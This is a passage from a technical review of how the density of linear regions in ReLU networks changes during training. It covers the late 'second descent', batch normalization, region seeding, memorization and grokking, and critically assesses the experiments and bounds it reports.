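One possible reason density does not fall late in the training of policy networks is that they have no fixed training set to fit, so they may never reach the stage at which the second descent begins. When Cohan and colleagues trained networks by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an existing policy from recorded examples, the general rise in density disappeared. This suggests that the changing data matter, though they point out that differences in the starting weights could also be responsible.

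With soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the density started high, dropped rapidly and then rose. This roughly matches the first two of Humayun and colleagues' phases, but again nothing matches the last. Most of the tasks involved repetitive movements such as running, and Cohan and colleagues caution that results may differ on other tasks.

### Self-supervised networks

Self-supervised methods train a network without labels. They typically make two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping and blurring it, and train the network to give both similar representations (lists of output numbers). Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo also push the representations of different images apart. Self-distillation methods such as SimSiam and BYOL don't do this, and need other ways to stop the network from giving every image the same representation, a failure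 called collapse.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared these four methods with three that use labels: an ordinary classifier, triplet loss and SupCon. They expected that pushing different images apart would split regions, and that regions could merge without this push. They trained each network for 100 passes on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and used SplineCam on a plane through three images of different classes.

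| Method | Uses labels? | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy (%) | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0 | 12,817 | 80.1 | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3 | 7,365 | 82.0 | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6 | 11,349 | 80.7 | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5 | 4,297 | 75.7 | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4 | 8,731 | 70.9 | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2 | 3,653 | 75.2 | 10,731 |
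| BYOL | no | 67.7 | 3,730 | 76.4 | 20,946 |

Most of the self-supervised networks had far fewer regions than the supervised ones. To control for accuracy, Muthivhi and van Zyl compared SimCLR at the end of its training on MNIST with SupCon at an earlier point in training, when it was about as accurate. SupCon had about 7,200 regions and SimCLR had 4,297.

The table gives only weak support for their conclusion that such measurements can be reliable indicators of representation quality. On MNIST, SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions, but their accuracies differed by more than 11 percentage points. MoCo had more than twice as many regions as either and the lowest accuracy. Across all seven methods, networks with more regions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 on both datasets. The training settings also varied, with learning rates from 0.008 to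 0.04 and smaller batches for MoCo.

The other three measurements add little to the region count. The average area of a region is roughly the area of the window divided by the number of regions, so it gives almost the same information as the count. The average number of edges was between 3.52 and 3.57 in every network. Eccentricity, which measures how elongated a region is, varied only from 0.73 to 0.80. On MNIST it was higher for the self-distillation methods than for the contrastive ones, but on FashionMNIST the contrastive methods had the higher average. Muthivhi and van Zyl calculated it from the sides of an upright rectangle around each region, so a thin region tilted at 45 degrees would get the same value as a square.

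SupCon's region count rose by 137% on MNIST in the first ten passes, then declined slightly from about the 20th. The self-supervised networks' counts fell early. The contrastive methods' counts then grew steadily, while self-distillation's rose a little and slowly declined. These changes partly support the idea that pushing images apart splits regions. They do not test whether regions migrate from the images to the decision boundary between them, because the count covers the whole window and such a move would not change it.

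The most useful result is that the number of regions fell well before a common warning sign of collapse appeared. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a part of SimSiam that normally prevents collapse. The number of regions had dropped sharply by step 100, and only about 5% of the original regions remained by step 150. The usual warning sign, a decline in the standard deviation of the representations across images, began to last only around step 400. Qi and colleagues saw a similar loss of regions in supervised networks that failed to form a useful decision boundary.

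The region count could therefore reveal collapse earlier than the standard deviation does, at least when collapse is this severe. But healthy self-supervised networks also lose regions early in training, so detecting collapse this way would require a threshold that separates them from collapsing networks, and one deliberately broken network is not enough to set it.

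## What causes the late fall in density, and what prevents it

Humayun and colleagues found the second descent by experiment but could not fully explain it. They note that a classifier's output bends mostly at the decision boundary, so one would expect a network to concentrate its neuron boundaries there. But this doesn't explain why the neuron boundaries move there so late.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* makes the main attempt at a theory. It gives upper bounds on the smoothed density that depend on the rank of the network's features and the size of its weights, both of which can shrink during training. Other evidence comes from experiments that change one training setting at a time. Their clearest result is that batch normalization largely prevents the fall.

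### The rank of learned features

Near any input, a layer's pre-activations are an affine function of the input. The slopes of this function form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row for each neuron. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which moving the input changes the layer. If 200 neurons all respond only to the overall brightness of an image, the rank is 1, because no other change to the image affects them. Patel and Montúfar average this rank over the data and call the result the local rank. In their experiments, they count only directions whose effect exceeds a small threshold.

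Their Theorem 5 links rank to density in two steps. In the formula for the smoothed density, the probability density of each noisy bias peaks at 1/(√(2π)σ), so the smoothed density is at most this peak times the sum of all the gradient lengths.

The rank limits that sum. Suppose a layer has n neurons and rank k, and it magnifies small changes in the input by at most a factor of C. The squared gradient lengths add up to at most kC², so the lengths add up to at most C√(nk). For 200 neurons and C = 1, the limit is 141 when the rank is 100 and 20 when the rank is 2. The published theorem uses the number of inputs instead of √n, which makes the limit looser for typical image networks but can make it too low for a very wide network with only one or two inputs.

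The theorem has two weaknesses as an explanation of the second descent. First, C can grow while the rank falls, which would cancel the effect. Second, the theorem uses the peak of the bias density, which amounts to assuming that every boundary passes through the data. If a first-layer boundary moves away from the data without turning, its gradient stays the same and so does the limit. Region migration is this kind of movement, so the theorem doesn't capture it directly.

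The theorem also includes a bound in the other direction, under which a low density forces the approximate rank to be low. This bound contains the factor exp(−η²/2σ²) and is useful only if η is larger than most of the pre-activations. If that requires η = 5σ, the factor is about 0.000004, and the bound barely constrains the rank.

In experiments, density and local rank are much more closely related than these limits suggest. Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons to predict two Gaussian outputs from 100 Gaussian inputs, with random correlations between inputs and outputs. Both local rank and density dropped suddenly late in training. Over six runs with different input-output correlations, the correlation between density and local rank was 0.852 at layer 2, 0.957 at layer 3 and 0.985 at layer 4.

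This task favours the theory, though. With jointly Gaussian data, the best least-squares prediction is a linear function of the input, and with two outputs its rank is at most 2. A good solution therefore needs few directions and no bends near the data. Also, two curves that both drop once during training will be highly correlated whether or not one drop causes the other.

On 1,000 MNIST images, the local rank changed in a more complicated way, but it still fell at about the same time as the density's second drop. This is some evidence that the link is not limited to Gaussian data.

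### The size of the weights

The gradient of a deep neuron is a product of weight matrices, one for each layer up to that neuron. Halving every weight therefore halves the gradients in the first layer and divides those in the fourth by 16, if the same neurons stay on. Patel and Montúfar use this to derive an upper limit on the density (Proposition 8). The limit grows with the L-th power of the weight norm, where L is the number of layers and the weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters.

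They state the limit in terms of the smallest weight norm that a network of that shape needs to compute the same function. But one function can have very different densities depending on how its neurons are scaled, as the example of max(0, 2x − 1) showed. The limit is therefore guaranteed to hold only if it uses the norm of the network's actual weights.

Patel and Montúfar explain the late fall by dividing training into two phases. In the early phase, known as the lazy or kernel regime, a network fits its examples while its weights stay close to their starting values. They prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, the density also stays close to its starting value during this phase. If the parameters move by a total distance of at most ε, the density changes by at most a constant times ε.

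This constant is large when the noise σ is small. With σ = 0.05, shifting one neuron's bias by 0.1 lowers the density at its old breakpoint by 86%. The constant printed in the proof accounts only for changes in the length of the weights, so it is too small for this example. "Close to the starting weights" therefore means close compared with σ.

The explanation of the late phase uses a result that Lyu and colleagues published in 2024 on training with a small weight decay λ, which pulls all the weights towards zero at every step. After a long lazy phase, the network enters a "rich" phase, where its weights move towards a solution that fits the data with a small norm. The norm is then proportional to (log 1/λ)^(1/L). Raising it to the power L gives an upper bound on the density proportional to log(1/λ).

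This limit depends only weakly on the weight decay λ. Cutting λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the limit, since log(1/λ) rises from 4.6 to 9.2.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Density barely changes while the weights stay near their start | Proved for one hidden layer |
| The limit on density grows with the L-th power of the weight norm | Follows from the product form of the gradients |
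| Training is first lazy and then rich | Borrowed from Lyu and colleagues, whose proof requires a smooth network |
| The late weight norm is proportional to (log 1/λ)^(1/L) | Borrowed from the same work |
| The late density is at most proportional to log(1/λ) | Informal, since it depends on the borrowed steps |
| Training lowers the density | Not proved |

The borrowed steps are a heuristic here because a ReLU network is not smooth at its neuron boundaries. Patel and Montúfar suggest that a more careful analysis might extend the proof to ReLU networks. They also derive a limit from a theorem by Timor and colleagues (2023). The theorem shows that if the network is deep enough, the smallest-norm solution of a classification problem has weight matrices close to low rank. The limit holds only at the exact minimum, which training may never reach.

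Another, more basic gap is that the density need not fall when its upper limit does. In the same example, reducing the inner weight w from 4 to 1 cuts the limit to a quarter of its value, but the density at x = 1, some distance from the boundary, rises from almost zero to 0.48.

Patel and Montúfar have some evidence that a network leaves the lazy regime around the time of the fall in density. They trained a network with one layer of 5,000 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images, and drew two-dimensional maps of its weight vectors after 494 steps and after a million. By the later step, the density had dropped and the weight vectors had formed clusters. This fits the account, but the evidence is a visual comparison of two moments in one run.

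### Conflicting results on weight decay

If small weights cause the second descent, more weight decay should make it earlier or deeper. In Patel and Montúfar's runs, the descent tended to come earlier with stronger weight decay, and the final density was lower. A linear fit on the theoretical limit explained about 70% of the variation in final density.

Humayun and colleagues describe the effect of weight decay in three different ways, all referring to the same set of curves. In their summary table, they write that raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delays the improvement on adversarial examples. In the main text, they write that the effect is not monotonic, because weight decay can either delay or hasten region migration, depending on its strength. In the appendix, they write that more weight decay delays or removes the second descent. They also describe the source of the curves inconsistently,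 as a fully connected network on MNIST in the caption and table but a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in the main text.

The teams may disagree partly because they looked for different things. According to the same appendix, strong weight decay also shortens the ascent and lowers its peak. If the density never rises much, it can't fall much afterward, so the second descent can disappear even though the final density is low. Humayun and colleagues also used a weight decay of 1, which is 100 times the value in their other MNIST experiments, so a moderate amount could still have the effect that Patel and Montúfar report.

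The teams also used different measures, and shrinking a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor changes only one of them, the smoothed density. Applying both measures to the same networks, trained with several strengths of weight decay, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

Weight decay cannot be the whole cause. Humayun and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay, except on MNIST, and their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 still went through a second descent. The log(1/λ) limit is infinite when λ is zero, so it does not constrain these runs. Without weight decay, a classifier that already fits its examples can also keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, which would raise the weight-norm limit while the crossing count falls.

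### Depth, width and batch size

Larger networks reached the second descent sooner in Humayun and colleagues' experiments. The table lists the changes they made and how each affected when performance on adversarial examples improved.

| Change | Network and data | Improvement came |
|---|---|---|
| Depth from 2 to 6 | Fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Layers from 6 to 12 | GPT, Shakespeare text | earlier |
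| Width from 20 to 2,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Filters from 16 to 64 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |

The results for width don't fit a simple version of the lazy-to-rich account. In standard theory, widening a network while keeping the usual starting weights tends to make training lazier, which should delay the fall. The account might still be right if other things that change with width, such as learning speed, matter more in these networks.

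Width also affected the height of the peak. Around the training images, the highest crossing count grew as the width increased from 20 to 1,000 neurons. Some growth is expected, because wider networks have more neurons to count, but the peak fell when the width doubled to 2,000. Humayun and colleagues suggest that very wide networks have a built-in tendency to form fewer bends near their training examples. Around test images and random points, the peak levelled off.

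Depth had a less consistent effect on the peak. In one set of MNIST runs, deeper networks had a gentler rise and a sharper late fall. In another set, and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, deeper networks had a higher peak. As with width, dividing the density by the number of neurons would make these comparisons clearer.

Humayun and colleagues attribute the earlier fall with larger batches to less noise in the gradient, since a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the loss changes. But a step with 512 images processes eight times as much data as a step with 64, so a fall that starts after fewer steps could still start after more images. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

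### How batch normalization moves a boundary

Batch normalization adjusts each neuron's pre-activation, usually just before the activation function, using the mean and standard deviation over the current mini-batch, the small set of examples in one training step. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β.

For a neuron with weights w and bias b, let u be an input to its layer and let ū be the average of these inputs over the mini-batch. The pre-activation is w·u + b, and its average is w·ū + b. Subtracting the average leaves w·(u − ū), so the bias b cancels. If s is the standard deviation, the adjusted pre-activation is

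γ · w·(u − ū)/s + β.

The neuron switches where this is zero, which means

w·(u − ū) = −(β/γ)·s.

The distance from ū to this boundary is |β/γ| · s/‖w‖. Since s/‖w‖ is the standard deviation of the mini-batch in the direction of w, the boundary is |β/γ| standard deviations from ū. (In practice, the formula for s includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Training usually starts with β = 0 and γ = 1, so at first every boundary in the layer passes through the mini-batch mean.

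For example, suppose a neuron has a single input, w = 1 and b = −20, and the inputs in a mini-batch are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Without batch normalization, the neuron switches on at an input of 20, so it is off for all four inputs. With batch normalization, the boundary starts at the mean, 5. If β rises to 0.5, the boundary moves to 3.9, since the standard deviation is about 2.24. Changing b to −100 does not move the boundary, and adding 1,000 to every input moves it by 1,000.

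Humayun and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Balestriero and Baraniuk that, with β = 0 and each boundary's direction fixed, batch normalization places the boundary where its average squared distance from the mini-batch is smallest. In the example, this average is 5 for a boundary at the mean and 230 for one at 20.

A boundary can be close to the mini-batch in this sense without being close to any example. If half the inputs are near −10 and the other half near 10, the mean is 0, and the boundary starts about 10 away from all of them. If each group were a separate class, the boundary would lie between the classes, where region migration is supposed to move boundaries. The derivation therefore shows that batch normalization keeps boundaries among the data, but measurements are needed to determine whether it keeps them near individual images.

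### What happened to the second descent

Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization after every convolution in a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through all three phases. The crossing counts were higher, and the first descent disappeared. The count eventually fell after a long rise, but it stayed higher than in the network without batch normalization.

The improvement on adversarial examples did not occur in this network. In their summary, they report that the improvement either does not occur or comes much later for both the convolutional network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They also trained a ResNet18 with batch normalization on the full ImageNet, and the count around 1,000 test images kept rising until the end of the run.

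The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 comparison, in which the runs with and without batch normalization were otherwise identical. On ImageNet, the count was measured only around test images, and there was no matching run without batch normalization. ImageNet is also a much larger and harder dataset than CIFAR-10, so a second descent might just need longer training.

Batch normalization moves the boundaries of the linear regions, but it also changes the size of the gradients and the speed of learning, and it makes the output for each training image depend on the rest of the mini-batch. Any of these could limit robustness. To test whether the boundaries are responsible, one could train with batch normalization, push the boundaries away from the data by a separate method, and check whether the improvement in robustness returns.

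Most standard convolutional image classifiers use batch normalization, but Humayun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. A late fall in density may therefore be uncommon in such classifiers as people normally train them.

### Counting the extra regions exactly

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, study how the boundaries divide a square or box-shaped window around the mean of the data. For a layer with two inputs, they use an exact formula:

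regions = 1 + cuts + interior intersections.

Here "cuts" is the number of boundary lines that pass through the window, and "interior intersections" is the number of pairs of lines that cross inside it. The formula works because each line added to the window creates one region for itself and one for each earlier line it crosses there. For example, a line that crosses three earlier lines inside the window passes through four regions and splits each in two, so it adds four regions.

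The formula requires that no three lines meet at one point. In higher dimensions, it also counts sets of three or more boundaries, up to the number of dimensions, that meet inside the window. Qi and colleagues prove that the formula also holds in deeper layers, within each region that the earlier layers form.

When many lines cut through a window, their crossings can add far more regions than the cuts themselves. 128 lines form 129 regions if none cross inside the window and 8,257 if every pair crosses there at a different point. At the start of training with batch normalization, all 128 lines pass through the mini-batch mean, so they form only 256 regions, like slices of a pie. Once the values of β differ slightly, the lines no longer meet at a single point, and the number of regions can jump to near the maximum.

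With batch normalization, there is also a guaranteed minimum number of regions. Consider a window that extends a distance r from the mini-batch mean along each coordinate, and let s_max be the largest standard deviation of any coordinate. Apart from the tiny constant in the formula for s, a neuron's boundary must cut the window if

|β/γ| · s_max < r.

The number of regions is therefore at least 1 plus the number of neurons that meet this condition, and a similar condition guarantees some of the intersections. Neither condition involves the biases or the location of the data. Without batch normalization, the number of regions can fall to 1, because large enough biases can push every boundary out of the window.

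This comparison is between guarantees, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such unhelpful biases. Qi and colleagues show that batch normalization raises the expected number of regions if it raises the expected numbers of cuts and intersections. They don't prove that it raises either number, so they test both effects on trained networks.

The exact counts come from experiments on three synthetic datasets with two inputs and 200 examples each. Matching networks with and without batch normalization were trained for 100 passes through the data, using ten random starts. The table shows the average number of regions in a window around the mean of the data.

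| Data | Hidden layers | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested rings, five classes | 1 × 128 | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two crescents | 1 × 128 | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random points | 1 × 128 | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Nested rings, five classes | 3 × 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two crescents | 3 × 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random points | 5 × 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 |

Batch normalization roughly doubled or tripled the number of linear regions in the networks with one layer of 128 neurons, and increased it 5 to 15 times in the deeper ones. Across all the single-layer networks, including narrower ones, the number reached 71–85% of the maximum with batch normalization and 24–55% without it. At least 80% of the extra regions came from intersections. This share was at least 95% in the networks with 128 neurons, because extra cuts can add at most 128 regions.

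Exact counts are impractical for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so Qi and colleagues measured the share of boundaries that cut a window around the mean of each layer's inputs. In all three hidden layers they examined, this share was at least as high with batch normalization as without it for every window radius from 0.01 upwards. The comparison is most direct in the first layer, because inputs to deeper layers can differ in scale between the two networks. The networks with batch normalization also had more regions on two-dimensional slices.

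These results confirm that batch normalization gathers boundaries around the centre of the data, but they don't show that it prevents the second descent. With 200 examples and mini-batches of 64, 100 passes are only about 400 training steps, while the second descent on MNIST began after about 10,000. The windows are also centred on the mean of the data, not on individual examples. The mean may lie between classes, so density can be high there even if there are large empty regions around the examples themselves.

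After training, batch normalization uses stored averages instead of mini-batch statistics, so it becomes a fixed rescaling and shift that can be merged into the weights and biases. A network without batch normalization could therefore have the same partition into linear regions. Batch normalization affects density by changing which partition training reaches.

### Placing boundaries near the data on purpose

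If the late fall in density helps a network, one might expect extra boundaries near the data to be harmful. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, argue that they are useful early in training, because smaller regions let the network fit finer detail. Their method, region seeding, adds a penalty to the loss that pushes pre-activations towards zero:

penalty = α · η(t) · Σ λ_ℓ · ‖u_ℓ‖/n_ℓ.

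u_ℓ is the list of pre-activations in layer ℓ for one example, n_ℓ is the length of that list, and the sum runs over the layers. Training averages the penalty over each mini-batch. The constant α sets the overall strength, and λ_ℓ gives earlier layers more weight. In a five-layer network, λ_ℓ falls from 3.33 in the first layer to 0.67 in the last. The factor η(t) shrinks steadily from 1 to 0 during training, so the penalty is strongest at the start.

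The distance between an example and a neuron's boundary is |z| divided by the length of the gradient. Wei and colleagues prove that if |z| is small enough compared with that length, the boundary must pass through a given neighbourhood of the example. They also prove that each extra boundary in the neighbourhood adds at least one region, apart from degenerate cases such as overlapping boundaries.

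However, a network could also reduce the penalty by scaling down a neuron's weights and bias together, which would leave its boundary in place. To check for this, Wei and colleagues measured the distances from 500 examples to the boundaries in a small network with two inputs. The distances were clearly shorter with the penalty, so the boundaries had moved closer to the examples.

On synthetic data with two inputs, exact counts showed that networks trained with the penalty had more linear regions. This held for both fully connected and residual networks, with and without batch normalization. The classification loss also fell faster early in training with the penalty.

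Wei and colleagues then trained four image classifiers on ImageNet: VGG-19 without batch normalization, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. All four had higher validation accuracy in the early epochs with region seeding than without it. The gap then narrowed, and the final accuracy with region seeding was about the same or, in some cases, slightly higher.

Regions were not counted in the ImageNet networks, so the link between faster learning and extra regions is untested there. The vision transformer has no exact linear regions, yet its accuracy curves changed in much the same way. Smaller pre-activations might speed up learning for another reason, such as keeping more neurons close to the point where they switch.

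When Wei and colleagues kept the penalty at full strength throughout training, final accuracy was lower than when they phased it out. This fits the idea that boundaries near the data help early in training and that moving them away helps later. But a permanent penalty on pre-activations also limits how strongly neurons can respond, which could lower accuracy regardless of where the boundaries are. Wei and colleagues did not test their networks on adversarial examples or track the density around individual images late in training, so it is unknown whether region seeding delays the second descent, strengthens it or has no effect on it.

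## Memorization and delayed generalization

If boundaries near the data let a network fit finer detail, their density should be highest when it has the most to memorize. Humayun and colleagues tested this on MNIST by increasing the training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images, once with correct labels and once with random ones, which a network can only memorize. Their paper and *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* report the following effects of a larger training set.

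| | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent | Gradually disappears | Lasts longer and reaches a higher peak |
| Second descent | Comes earlier | Comes later |

One would expect this if density tracked memorization. Two similar images of a 7 can share a large region when both are labeled correctly, but if one is labeled 2 and the other 9, the output has to change between them.

The curves are plotted against training steps, which complicates the comparison. With batches of 200, 10,000 steps make 2,000 passes through 1,000 images but only about 33 through 60,000. Part of the delay with random labels might arise because the network has seen each image fewer times.

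Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, provide a way to estimate this effect. They trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula for the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy. The formula is a + b/n, where n is the number of images, b is about 75,000, and a is 34.7 for random labels and 10.3 for correct ones. With random labels, it gives 59 passes for the smallest set and 36 for the largest. Each pass through the largest set takes 16 times as many steps, so the total number of steps rises about tenfold even though each image is seen fewer times.

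With correct labels, the same formula gives about a 5.5-fold increase in the number of steps, but the second descent came earlier in Humayun and colleagues' experiment. Counting steps therefore can't explain why the descent came earlier in that experiment and later in the one with random labels, though it could exaggerate the delay with random labels.

The networks trained on random labels still went through the second descent, but later. Their accuracy on new images can't rise above chance, so density near the data can fall without generalization.

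### Why total counts barely change

Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that memorization made little difference to the number of regions. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST, randomizing a growing share of the labels. They counted regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a training image, and averaged over 40 training runs. The count stayed close to 96, the number of neurons, and was only slightly higher with more random labels. When they trained networks to memorize labels for random points in the plane, the number of regions rose by a small factor at every learning rate they tried.

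The number of linear regions near an image can change much more than the total number, because boundaries can move towards the image without creating new regions. Suppose two neuron boundaries cross a line within 0.005 of a training image in one network, and six do in another. The second network has three times as many boundaries near the image, but the line can still have 96 regions in both networks, most of them far from the image.

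Hanin and Rolnick also proved that multiplying all the biases in a ReLU network by a number c stretches or shrinks the whole partition around the origin by that factor, without changing the total number of regions. The density of regions near a data point can therefore change while the total stays the same. In the three-neuron example from the first section, the slanted boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1 passes through the point (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the biases by 0.1 moves this boundary to x₁ + x₂ = 0.1. There are still seven regions, but the boundary nearest to (0.5, 0.5) is now half a unit away.

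The two sets of results are compatible because the total number of linear regions mostly reflects the number of neurons, while the local number depends on where the neurons' boundaries lie.

### More memorization without more regions

Memorization does not always raise the number of linear regions, even near the data. Gamba and colleagues counted regions between shifted copies of training images and found that wrong labels raised the count in ResNet18 but lowered it in VGG8.

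They also tested data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as shifted ones. In ResNet18, only 3% of the paths crossed more regions without augmentation, although the function bent more on all of them. This result was also surprising, because augmentation makes it harder to fit the details of any single copy, and one would therefore expect more regions without it. In VGG8, 66% of the paths crossed more regions without augmentation, but this figure varied too much between training runs to show a clear direction.

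Network width can also hide the effect of memorization. When Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s with 20% wrong labels, the number of regions kept growing with width even after the networks were wide enough to fit every label. If the count measured memorization, it should have levelled off at that point, since the wider networks had no more wrong labels to fit.

A low count can also mean that memorization has failed. When Qi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, the number of regions peaked at 500 points, fell to 3,152 with 1,000 points, 1,925 with 2,000 and 621 with 5,000, and had collapsed by 10,000. They call this "expressivity saturation". The points fill the square, so the difference between local and total counts matters little here. The network with the lowest density around its data had neither memorized nor generalized.

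The size of the collapse depends on the optimizer. The network started with about 1,151 regions. With 5,000 points, it had 452 after 10,000 passes with the usual optimizer, Adam, and 962 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

The effect was milder in three dimensions. A network with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 12,660 regions. After 100 passes, it had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. These runs were much shorter, so they don't show where the counts would have settled.

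The density of linear regions near the data can help show how memorization develops in a single network, if its training accuracy is also known. A falling density could mean that the network now fits its training examples with fewer regions around them, or that it never fit them.

### Could density reveal the training set?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular example was in a network's training set. This can be a privacy problem, for instance if everyone in the set has a certain disease. Humayun and colleagues suggest that density might indicate how vulnerable a network is to such attacks, because their MNIST networks had clearly different crossing counts around training and test images during the ascent and the second descent.

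The gap was almost absent in the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. It also varied by layer, from distinct in shallow layers to negligible in deeper ones. On MNIST, the count was higher around training images during the ascent but could drop below the count around test images during the second descent. An attacker would therefore need to know how far training had gone to tell whether a high count suggested that an image was in the training set.

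A clear gap between averages also doesn't make it easy to tell whether an individual image was used in training. Suppose the average count is 60 around training images and 50 around test images, with a standard deviation of 30 in each group. With 1,000 images per group, the 99% confidence intervals for the two averages would be well apart. But if the counts follow bell curves, an attacker who guesses "training image" whenever the count is above 55 would be right only about 57% of the time.

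A network without a gap isn't necessarily safe, either. If a network classifies every training image and 70% of test images correctly, an attacker can guess "training image" when the prediction is correct and "test image" when it is wrong. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, these guesses are right 65% of the time, whatever the density.

One could test this directly by training many networks on random halves of a dataset, measuring the crossing count around every image, and checking how well it distinguishes training images from held-out ones. The test should include a comparison with attacks that use only the loss or the network's confidence, because computing the count also requires access to the pre-activations. If the count adds nothing to those attacks, it has no practical value for this purpose.

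### Two grokking experiments

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalizes, which makes grokking a better test of what the late fall in density means. Networks trained on MNIST do not normally grok, so Humayun and colleagues multiplied all the starting weights and biases by eight to induce it, following earlier work by Liu and colleagues.

This change hardly affects the partition in the first layer, because scaling a neuron's weights and bias together leaves its boundary in place. But with four layers of weights and small biases, it multiplies the output by about 8⁴, or 4,096. Training then starts from a very steep function, and the network can fit its 1,000 training images long before it classifies new ones well.

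The crossing count went through these stages:

1. It rose from early in training, with almost no first descent.
2. It reached a peak and fell back.
3. It rose to a second peak just before test accuracy began to climb.
4. It fell for the rest of training.

*Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* interprets the two peaks as a sign that a network adds boundaries near its training points both when it memorizes and when it generalizes. This conflicts with the simpler idea that a network adds boundaries near the data only when it memorizes.

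Deeper networks had a higher peak and generalized later, and their count then fell faster. Humayun and colleagues link the higher peak to a greater capacity to memorize. However, each extra layer also multiplies the starting output by eight, so the deeper networks started from a more extreme scale. That alone could explain the longer delay. An experiment could separate the two explanations by choosing the scale for each depth so that all the networks start with outputs of the same size.

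The second experiment used a transformer trained on modular addition, the kind of task on which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. Humayun and colleagues measured the crossing count in its fully connected layers and again found that it fell late in training, during grokking. This extends the finding to a network that grokked without enlarged starting weights.

The meaning of "near the data" is less clear for this task. The inputs are pairs of whole numbers, which the network first turns into lists of numbers called embeddings. The count covers small neighbourhoods around the embeddings, but no other input pair lies in those neighbourhoods. The embeddings also change during training. If they grow while the radius r stays the same, the neighbourhoods become smaller relative to them, and the count can fall even if the arrangement of boundaries has only changed in scale.

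### The linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, designed a different measure for tasks like this. Their linear mapping number estimates how many affine functions one would need to describe a network's behaviour on a set of examples. It works for any activation function. To compute it:

1. Take two examples and place 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
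2. Run the network on these points. For each output, calculate r², the squared correlation between the output and the position along the line. Average r² over the outputs.
3. Do this for every pair of examples, and put the results in a matrix with ones on the diagonal.
4. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, take their absolute values and divide them by their sum, which gives a list of shares pᵢ.
5. Calculate the entropy S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The linear mapping number is 2^S.

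If the examples form c equal groups, with r² = 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, the result is exactly c. Other cases give fractional values. For two examples with r² = ℓ between them, the shares are (1 + ℓ)/2 and (1 − ℓ)/2.

| Output between two examples | r² | Linear mapping number |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Flat, then rising from the halfway point | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| Flat, with a sudden jump halfway | 0.75 | 1.46 |
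| Symmetric parabola | 0 | 2 |

These examples, calculated from the definition, show that the linear mapping number depends on how much the output bends. This answers part of Gamba and colleagues' objection, because a boundary between two nearly identical affine functions barely changes r². But the number is not a count of regions, since the second row has two linear regions and a linear mapping number of 1.38.

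The linear mapping number depends on the whole path from one example to another, so it doesn't measure density near the examples either. If boundaries move away from two examples and gather halfway between them, the output along the path becomes a steep step and r² approaches 0.75. Region migration can therefore leave the linear mapping number well above 1.

Liu and colleagues tested this number on three small tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and comparing two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit (XOR). They trained networks with smooth activation functions and measured paths from the first hidden layer to the output. In all three tasks, the number fell steadily after the network had fitted its training examples, until it reached 100% test accuracy. During this phase, the number had a nearly linear relationship with the test loss, while the total size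 of the weights had a more complicated one.

For addition, the network's outputs between examples were close to linear at the start, less so after it had memorized its examples at step 200, and more linear again after it had generalized at step 7,600. This resembles the ascent and second descent of the crossing count. Only the first hidden layer showed the gradual change, while the second layer closely followed the training curve.

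In the XOR task, the number rose briefly after the network had generalized and then fell again, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating the four possible pairs of binary digits separately, which would require 5 × 4 = 20 mappings with five digits, and treating (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case, which would require 5 × 3 = 15. They did not look inside the network to check. If they are right, a rise in complexity can reflect a switch between two correct solutions.

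### Two phases of learning?

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) combine these findings into a broader theory in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*. In this theory, a network first fits its training examples quickly, then slowly discards details it does not need, a phase they call compression or coarse-graining. Training algorithms do not aim for compression directly, which may be why it takes so long.

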